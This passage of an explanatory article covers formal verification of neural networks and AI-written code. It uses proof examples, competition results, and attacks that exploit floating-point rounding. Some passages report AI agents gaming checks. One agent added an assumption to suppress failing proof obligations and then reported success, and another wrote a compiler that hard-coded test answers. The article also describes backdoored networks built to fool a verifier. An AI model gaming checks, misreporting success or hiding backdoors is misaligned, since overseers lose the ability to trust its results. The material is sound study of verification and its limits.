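# Formal verification of neural networks and AI-written code, and what it guarantees against adversaries

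## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

Formal verification means proving, in a form a computer can check, that a program or device has a stated property. For most of its history, it took too much work to be practical for ordinary software. The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues in *Pre-QED* (2026).

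AI systems now write such proofs, and the effort required has dropped sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The same change has happened in mathematics. Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, at 13 million lines.

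A *learned component* is a part of a system produced by machine learning. It may be a trained neural network or program code written by a language model. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label, using parameters set by training. Nobody wrote the rule it follows, and in general nobody can read that rule off the parameters. People can read code, but coding agents now produce it faster than anyone can review it, as Philipp notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026). In both cases, we lack the usual reassurance that a competent person understood the component while making it.

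Testing cannot replace proof for a claim about all inputs, because there are too many to try. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, which would take about 10^22 years to test at a billion per second. The number can be far larger for neural networks. If each pixel in a 28-by-28 greyscale picture can stay as it is or become one shade lighter or darker, there are already around 10^374 pictures to test. A random sample of these will reveal common faults, but an attacker looks for rare ones.

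Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that testing makes "exists" claims and verification makes "forall" claims. A failed test shows that a bad input exists, and anyone can rerun it. A thousand passed tests show only that those thousand inputs are fine. A system can also fit itself to its tests. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay on the website of Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, describes a C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks, which contains hard-coded values that satisfy the test suite. The essay claims that nobody can game a proof. This is true of the property in the theorem, but somebody still has to choose that property, and the choice leaves plenty of room for gaming.

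### A dose limiter and its contract

A *specification* is a formal statement of what a component must do. For a single function, it usually consists of a *precondition*, which must hold before the function runs, and a *postcondition*, which must hold when it returns. Programmers call the pair a contract. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, explains that the caller must establish the precondition, while the programmer who writes the function may assume it and must establish the postcondition. A *formal proof* is an argument that a component meets its specification, in which every step follows by the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check all of it.

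Suppose a language model has written the part of an infusion pump's software that limits doses. The function receives a requested dose and a cap, both whole numbers. Its contract is that for every request and every cap of at least 0, the result lies between 0 and the cap. Here is the code in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a system for proofs:

```lean
def limitDose (request cap : Int) : Int :=
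  if request < 0 then 0
  else if request > cap then cap
  else request
```

And the theorem, with its proof:

```lean
theorem limitDose_safe (request cap : Int) (h : 0 ≤ cap) :
    0 ≤ limitDose request cap ∧ limitDose request cap ≤ cap := by
  unfold limitDose
  split
  · omega      -- request below 0
  · split
    · omega    -- request above the cap
    · omega    -- request already in range
```

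The precondition is `h : 0 ≤ cap`. The postcondition is the statement between the colon and `:= by`, where `∧` means "and". No precondition restricts the request, so the theorem covers absurd requests as well as sensible ones.

The proof has one case for each branch of the code. If the request is below 0, the function returns 0, which is no more than the cap because the cap is at least 0. If the request is above the cap, the function returns the cap, which is at least 0 by the precondition and no more than itself. Otherwise the request is neither below 0 nor above the cap, and the function returns it unchanged. In the Lean proof, `split` produces the cases and `omega`, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic, proves each one. A few lines can cover infinitely many inputs because no step depends on any particular number.

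With a cap of −5 and a request of 10, the function returns −5, a negative dose. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply here because the cap violates its precondition. Some other part of the pump has to guarantee that the cap is never negative.

Properties of neural networks take the same form. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes verification as proving whether a network satisfies or violates a given input-output property. One much-studied property is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same label as x₀ to every input whose coordinates each lie within a small number ε of those of x₀. The precondition is that the input is this close to x₀, and the postcondition is that the label is the same. A *network verifier* is a program that tries to prove or refute such a property for all inputs that meet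 the precondition at once. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives three possible results: a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion.

### Proof assistants and automated program verifiers

Lean is a *proof assistant*, software in which people or programs state theorems and a computer checks the proofs step by step. Rocq and Isabelle are others. *Lecture 14* (Subramanian, 2026), the notes to an MIT lecture by Cameron Freer, explains that in Lean a proposition is a type, in the sense in which "integer" is a type in a programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. The computer can therefore check a proof mechanically, by checking that the object has the right type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, `limitDose_safe` is a function that takes a request, a cap and a proof that the cap is at least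 0, and returns a proof that the result is in range.

The *kernel* is the small part of the proof assistant that checks proof objects. Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++. Everything that runs before the kernel is a search for a proof, and that search doesn't have to be reliable. For example, `omega` is a program that tries to build a proof object, and if a bug makes it build a bad one, the kernel should reject it. Similarly, if a language model guesses a proof incorrectly, the guess wastes computing time but does not produce a false theorem unless the kernel has a fault. Kernels have had faults, so careful users also run an *independent checker*, a separately written program that rechecks what the kernel accepted.

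Someone who exports a Lean proof and checks it separately has to trust only the kernel, according to *Trust*, a guide to what a Lean proof relies on. Other users also have to trust the parser and the elaborator, which translate the text on the screen into the kernel's language. Subramanian's description of the kernel as the only component that users must trust is therefore a bit too strong.

An *automated program verifier* such as Dafny or Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) works differently. In Dafny the programmer writes the contract next to the code:

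```dafny
method LimitDose(request: int, cap: int) returns (dose: int)
  requires 0 <= cap
  ensures 0 <= dose <= cap
{
  if request < 0 { dose := 0; }
  else if request > cap { dose := cap; }
  else { dose := request; }
}
```

This text contains no proof, and Dafny needs none for a function this simple. Dafny translates the code and the contract into logical formulas that describe a violation: a cap of at least 0, a path through the code, and a result outside the range. It passes these formulas to Z3, a general-purpose solver. If Z3 finds numbers that fit, they may point to a bug, and the programmer can run the code on them. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", no violation exists and Dafny accepts the code.

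This helps AI systems as well as people. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same 77 textbook algorithms in several systems. Gemini-3 Flash completed 40.3% of them in Dafny but 7.8% in Lean, where it had to construct the proofs explicitly.

In exchange for this convenience, users must trust the solver instead of the kernel, and the solver is large and complex. Philipp stresses that a "satisfiable" answer comes with an example anyone can check, whereas an "unsatisfiable" answer normally comes with nothing to inspect. A *soundness bug*, a fault that lets a checker or verifier accept something false, therefore produces a success message that looks like any other. Z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs, and the translation from code to formulas can also be wrong. Solvers can reduce the risk by producing a *certificate*, a record of the proof that a much simpler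 program can check without repeating the search, but the usual AI coding pipelines do not generate certificates.

### The form of every guarantee

Whichever tool did the checking, the result has this form:

> If the trusted base is correct and the assumptions hold, then for every input x that satisfies P, the output f(x) satisfies Q.

P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, which may mention the input too, as the dose limiter's does. The *trusted base* is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote and verified, describes it as a set of facts "none of which the proofs themselves establish". The assumptions are about the conditions in which the component runs. For the pump, they include that every dose passes through the limiter and that no other code changes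 the number afterwards. The division between the trusted base and the assumptions is partly a matter of convention, but somebody should write both down.

OSS-Verify, the project by Anthropic and the company Theorem behind the 123 libraries, is a full-scale example of this form. It compiles a library and its fuzz harness, a small program developers already use to feed the library random data, into one executable. P is that the input is smaller than 64 MB. Q is that the program terminates normally, with no memory-safety violation and no failed assertion. Lim and colleagues divide the trusted base into three parts: the harness and the theorem statement; the mathematical model of the processor and operating system; and the Rocq proof checker with the machine it runs on. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and people need to read essentially none of them, but they do need to read the statement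 and the model. The model describes a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded Linux process, so the theorem does not directly cover the same library compiled for a laptop with a different processor.

Each part of the form leaves something unproven, including f, the thing that the theorem is about. A proof about source code covers the executable only if the compiler is correct, and *The Prover Is the Judge* lists its unverified compiler among the remaining risks. The software in that paper also gets its random numbers and network connections from code outside the *verification boundary*, the line between code covered by proofs and code trusted without proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) has the same limit. Audits found no sign that the AI agent had added assumptions of its own, but the guarantee still depends on Verus, Z3, human-written contracts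 and a trusted library.

P can exclude inputs for reasons unrelated to the software's purpose. An AI agent translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original if the file is smaller than one gibibyte. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* calls this bound an artifact of how the agent built the proof. The theorem doesn't cover larger files, though the code may well work on them.

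Finally, Q can be too weak. A dose limiter that returned 0 for every request would satisfy the contract above and leave every patient untreated. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and describe only particular verified properties of a system, with a list of what is trusted, what is proven and what is not. That seems right. For security, it also matters who is attacking.

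### Three adversaries

**An attacker who chooses the inputs** is the adversary that a proof handles best. The proof covers every input that satisfies P, including the worst one, so the attacker can't find one that violates Q. Trying to prove such a theorem also exposes bugs that random testing would probably miss. OSS-Verify found some that only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger. The attacker's best option is to violate P. For example, someone who can set the pump's cap as well as the request can make the cap negative. Dafny prevents this where it also verifies the calling code, because it requires a proof of the precondition at every call. If unverified code makes the call, nothing enforces the precondition unless somebody adds a check.

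**An adversary who writes the proof** tries to get a false or empty theorem past the checker. This used to be a minor concern because the people who wrote proofs generally wanted them to be right. The Lean manual now recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A model can produce such a proof without intending to deceive anyone. If training or a prompt rewards it for passing the check, a hidden assumption that makes the check pass also earns the reward. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that suppressed failing proof obligations by adding an assumption and then reported success.

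**An attacker can exploit what the specification omits**, even if the proof is flawless and every tool worked correctly. Lim and colleagues constructed a small example, a library that reads data from a stream in chunks. Its fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this never crashes. But the library limits each read to the total size of the stream instead of the amount remaining. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream therefore gets 16 bytes from beyond the end, which is memory it should not be able to read. The theorem doesn't cover a second read, although reading twice is an ordinary, permitted use of the library.

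The dose limiter has a similar gap. Its contract limits the size of each dose but not the number of doses. An attacker who can send requests to the pump could ask for the maximum dose a thousand times in an hour, and every result would lie between 0 and the cap.

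## How is a property of a neural network proved?

Most work on proving properties of neural networks concerns networks built from one simple nonlinear function, the *rectified linear unit* or ReLU: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A *ReLU network* computes a series of layers, each of which is a list of numbers. If v is one layer, the next is

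> ReLU(Wv + b)

where W is a matrix and b a list of numbers, both set by training, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. The final layer usually leaves the ReLU out. Each entry is a *neuron*. A neuron is active if the number going into its ReLU is positive and inactive if it is negative.

If we knew which neurons were active, the network would be a linear function, and we could quickly answer questions about it with linear programming, a standard method for handling linear constraints. But different inputs activate different neurons, and a proof has to cover all of those inputs.

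### Small neighbourhoods and whole operating regions

Suppose a network N computes one score per label and gives the label c to an image x₀. Written as a formula, local robustness at x₀ is

> for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and every label j other than c: N_c(x) > N_j(x)

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 shades, ε = 1/255 allows every pixel to change by up to one shade.

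A proof of this statement applies only to inputs within ε of x₀, so it doesn't cover the next photograph the camera takes unless that photograph is also within ε of x₀. It also doesn't establish that c is the right label. To assess a classifier more generally, researchers try to prove the property separately for each of many test images and report how often they succeed.

Other properties cover a whole operating region and don't depend on a test input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and the positions and speeds are within a given range. A proof of this property applies in flight whenever the sensor readings fall in that range. Robustness can also be defined globally, as the property that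 any two inputs within a small distance of each other produce similar outputs. To prove this, the verifier must analyze two copies of the network at once over the full input range, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small networks.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

Consider the network

> y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

It computes the absolute value of x, so y lies between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

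*Interval propagation* computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. A sum of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the method can't rule that out because it ignores how the two neurons are related. In a deep network, each layer's intervals are computed from the loose intervals of the layer before, so they tend to get looser with each layer.

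*Linear bound propagation* keeps the connection by bounding each neuron with a linear expression instead of a number. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line joining its two endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. We apply this to both neurons and add:

> y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the property is proved. In general, if z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l).

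For a lower bound, we can choose the slope, because ReLU(z) ≥ az holds for any a between 0 and 1. If we use slope a for the first neuron and slope b for the second, we get y ≥ (a − b)x. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives only y ≥ −1, while equal slopes give the exact bound, y ≥ 0. A large network has many such slopes, and a technique called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to adjust them step by step and tighten the final bound.

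*Branch and bound* divides the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the first neuron is active, the second is inactive, and y = x. If x is at most 0, then y = −x. In both cases y lies between 0 and 1, which is the exact range.

Linear bounds had already given that range, but they are often too loose. Changing one sign gives the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose output always equals x. Katz and colleagues use a network with this behaviour as their running example. Suppose we want to prove that the output exceeds the input by at most 0.1. When x = 0, the linear bounds allow the first neuron to be 1/2 and the second to be 0, so they prove only that the difference is at most 1/2. Splitting on the sign of x makes both neurons linear, and the difference is exactly 0 in each half.

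A practical verifier combines these methods. It usually starts with a quick search for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds over the whole region. If the bounds don't prove the property, it picks a neuron that could be either active or inactive and creates two subproblems, one for each state. The extra constraint tightens the bounds in each subproblem. If the bounds for a subproblem still don't prove the property, the verifier splits it again. The proof is complete when the property is proved in every remaining subproblem. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges instead of the neurons can be more efficient.

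### Why the exact problem is hard

With n undecided neurons there may be 2^n cases. Clever splitting avoids most of them in practice, but Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but a method that could quickly find a violation whenever one exists would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

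The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this expression computes the example clause:

> 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

It equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for all n clauses and add up the results. The clauses can all be true together exactly when some input makes the sum equal n.

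The inputs of a network can be fractions, though, so the construction has to exclude everything except 0 and 1. One way is to add a second output, the sum over all inputs x of ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2). Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it's enough to require that this output be at most 0. (The device that Katz and colleagues print for this step fails, since it also admits x = 1/2, but the theorem is true.)

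Unless P = NP, every exact verifier will be slow on some networks. This doesn't determine how slow a verifier will be on networks that people actually train, which depends largely on how many neurons are undecided over the region in question.

### The aircraft study of 2017

Katz and colleagues studied ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its original design looked up each manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. Earlier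 certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad inputs between the simulated ones.

General-purpose solvers performed poorly. Z3, the solver behind Dafny, solved none of eight simple test queries with four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming, by temporarily allowing a mismatch between a neuron's input and output and then repairing it. It split on a neuron only after repeated repairs. Often, after it split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined the rest.

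The main experiment covered ten properties. These are five of them:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Never "clear of conflict" in a given region with the other aircraft directly ahead | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
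| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

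Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs and found that a proof can take much longer when it covers a larger region. For one input, a proof for changes of up to 0.01 took 6 seconds, and a proof for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

The ACAS Xu properties are now a routine test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of them. Some of the improvement comes from running the verifiers on graphics processors, but a large part comes from better bounds and splitting.

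The competition gives every tool the same *instances*, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The competition grew from 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in 2026. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

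Its results vary a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same class for a box of sentence encodings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in a region | 139 | 47 | 0 |
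| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label when chosen pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

An instance counts as solved whether the answer is a proof or a counterexample, so a high solved rate doesn't mean that the networks are safe. For example, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the traffic-sign instances, all by finding counterexamples.

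The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier nearly two thousand times the size of the vision transformers. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, and such a small change leaves most neurons' states fixed. The transformers are harder partly because they contain operations other than ReLU, such as the softmax, which turns scores into proportions. The competition's transformers are simplified versions with only two or three layers, and they label just 60–62% of ordinary test images correctly.

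The solved rates for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers apply to the harder cases, because the organisers of each benchmark removed the images that a basic pass of linear bounds could already prove. For the transformers, they also removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, far more than any other tool. I would not put much weight on that figure, because a verifier that answered "proved" every time would have got the same score.

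A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how much the search contributes. It looks for a counterexample, tries linear bounds once over the whole region, and never splits it. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Counterexamples are often easy to find, and most of the extra effort goes into proving that there are none.

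The tool vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 instances, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Several other tools gave wrong answers, which is one reason researchers such as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025) want verifiers to produce certificates small enough to check.

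The broadest properties are proved for the smallest networks. In the control-system benchmark, a proof holds for every state within the system's bounds, but a state is only two to six numbers. The sentence classifiers are small because a large language model first encodes each sentence, and the theorem covers only the small network that classifies the encoding.

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. *Certified training* computes bounds that are quick to calculate, such as intervals, and penalises the network when those bounds fail to rule out a wrong label. Success is usually measured by *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255, one network labelled 83.5%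 of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network with the same design, trained for ε = 8/255, labelled 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Training for robustness to larger changes therefore greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Even for networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 instances, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

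### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Bound propagation needs no idea of what a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such an idea could make proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's parameters, what algorithm it runs. The property they proved is also different from robustness. It is a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs:

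> average over all inputs t of [1 if the network's answer to t is correct, otherwise 0] ≥ b

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small one-layer transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so running a network on every one is a feasible way to prove its exact accuracy. But the computation this brute-force proof requires rises steeply with more numbers or a larger range.

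All the networks work in much the same way. The attention mechanism, which decides how much each position contributes to the answer, gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number one below it. The network then copies the number that received the most weight. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a theorem that a certain calculation on the parameters never overstates the accuracy, together with a run of that calculation. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

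| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The cubic proof checks only simplified inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For example, if the network is right on every simplified input made from 60, 30 and 5, and on every one made from 60, 30 and 12, then it is also right on the input 5, 12, 60, 30. This works because attention takes a weighted average over the positions, so a mixture of 5s and 12s can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. The proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

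The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by assuming the worst about some parts of the network separately. This brings back the problem with interval bounds, because when two terms both depend on the last number, minimising each one separately can give that number two different values at once. The averaging step in the table reduces this problem by moving the part of one term that depends mainly on the last number into the other term, so that the two parts vary together. This doubles the accuracy proved, with about the same amount of computation.

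Gross and colleagues also found that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Some proof strategies replace a matrix in the attention mechanism with a simple approximation that represents only the size of each number. At the same proof length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose matrix was closer to that approximation.

The main obstacle was error with no known structure. The approximation just described works well for the matrix as a whole. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each of the matrices that multiply together to produce it. Each error was small, but the bound on the total error had to cover the case where they combined in the worst possible way. That bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy bound *vacuous*, meaning too low to be informative.

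Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare explanations of networks that learn to combine elements of a group, such as rearrangements of five objects. The paper's new explanation gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs than earlier ones, which is good evidence that it captures more of what those networks do. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It explains how the ReLU layer computes its output, which earlier explanations had left out, and gives a formal proof.

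In all these cases, people had to work out the explanation and the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build the proof automatically, at least in principle, for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. It uses a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the activity in all the model's layers with one shared list of features. The proof follows the gap between the model's real activity and the crosscoder's description from layer to layer:

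> error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error in this layer)

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference between its inputs. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, the bound would allow an initial error to grow about 59,000-fold, whether or not the error grew in the model.

Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. Penalizing this during the crosscoder's training helped. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% without it. The method gives informative bounds for a single ReLU layer of the language model, but its bound for the whole model is still vacuous.

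## Can an attacker defeat a verified neural network?

Suppose a network verifier reports that a classifier gives the same label to every image within ε of some photograph. An attacker who wants a different label might succeed in three ways. The verifier may be faulty and have missed a counterexample in that region. The deployed network may differ from the verified one, because the theorem is about a mathematical function and the program that runs the network computes something slightly different. Or the attacker may use an image more than ε away from the photograph, which the theorem doesn't cover.

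Rounding errors can make a verifier faulty, and they can also make the deployed network differ from the verified one.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers normally do a network's arithmetic with *floating-point numbers*, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Around 10^16, the numbers it can represent are 2 apart, so 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

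> (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0
>
> (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times.

Ordinary networks don't contain such large numbers, but a neuron may add up hundreds of products, and each addition can introduce a small rounding error. The order of the additions depends on the software library, the processor and the algorithm, and on parallel hardware it can vary between runs. Many verifiers treat the network as if it used exact arithmetic. They also do their own calculations in floating point, often without tracking the errors.

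### Attacks on networks that the attacker can't change

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked two small image classifiers without altering them. One read handwritten digits from MNIST, with ε = 0.1, and the other labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε = 2/255. The verifier was MIPVerify, which turns the network and the property into a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) and uses Gurobi, a commercial solver, to look for a solution. MIPVerify is *complete*, meaning that, given enough time, it should either prove a property or find a counterexample.

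Jia and Rinard took a test image that MIPVerify had certified and dimmed it until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then used MIPVerify to find an image in the surrounding region on which the correct label had almost the smallest possible lead. Finally, they made random changes of at most 2 × 10^−7 to patches of this image, without leaving the region, and kept the changes that reduced the lead. They repeated this last step up to 1,000 times. Such small changes would barely affect the scores in exact arithmetic, but in floating point they alter the rounding throughout the network, and the scores fluctuate enough that a wrong label sometimes wins.

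They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing a convolution, the main operation in these networks. All five come with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

| Convolution method | Successes on digits (of 32) | Successes on photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
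| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes. In 18 cases the random changes were unnecessary because the deployed network already mislabeled the image that MIPVerify had produced.

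The attacker chose both the dimmed image and the altered one, and MIPVerify could only just certify the dimmed image, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of certified images are vulnerable. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier whose looser bounds require a bigger margin. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the dimmed ones, which suggests that most of the originals had margin to spare.

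An attacker who supplies the network can remove that margin. Jia and Rinard built a small network with two scores. The first is always 10^−7. The second comes from a neuron whose largest possible input is exactly 0 in exact arithmetic, so the neuron never activates and its score stays at 0. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors could push the second score above 10^−7, and the attack worked with all five convolution methods. A few extra layers can scale the scores to between −2 and 2 so that they look ordinary.

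### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also assumed that the attacker designs the network, but they used rounding to switch a neuron on or off. For some inputs, this neuron adds a huge number ω, its negative −ω, and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which changes the label. The solver inside MIPVerify may add them in a different order and get 0, which makes it appear that the label never changes. The fault is in the verifier, since the deployed network's result matches exact arithmetic.

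Zombori and colleagues tested 500 versions of the switch, each with 17 values of ω from 2^54 to 2^70, on three solvers. MIPVerify missed the counterexample every time. A weight of 2^54 would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, so they also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight is only about 2. At the smallest ω, MIPVerify missed the counterexample in between 92% and 99% of these disguised networks with all three solvers, and at larger values it missed the counterexample in all of them.

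They then added the switch to an existing digit classifier as a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Verification with ε = 0.1 should have revealed it, because the attacker only needs to brighten that pixel by slightly more than 0.05. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were open to attack, the same as for the original network, but the true figure was 100%.

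Zombori and colleagues found that this attack is easy to defend against by changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion. The network's accuracy stays the same, but ω and −ω no longer cancel and leave a remainder far larger than 1. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works but MIPVerify can detect it, as it did for 98.3% of the images in their test. The approval should then apply to the altered network, or the user should repeat the test with new random changes.

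An attacker can also reverse the trick, so that the switch is off in exact arithmetic and rounding turns it on. For example, 1 − ((10^16 + 1) − 10^16) is 0 in exact arithmetic but 1 in double precision if the machine evaluates the brackets as written. Even a faultless verifier would correctly prove that the mathematical network is harmless. The deployed network would misbehave only on machines that add in one order, so a test on a different kind of machine would miss the problem too. Bound-propagation verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly are not vulnerable to the attack on MIPVerify's solvers, but this one still works if they analyse only the mathematical network.

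### Making the theorem match the deployed network

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of allowing for rounding error by proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the effect of rounding is so small, particularly if an attacker designed the network.

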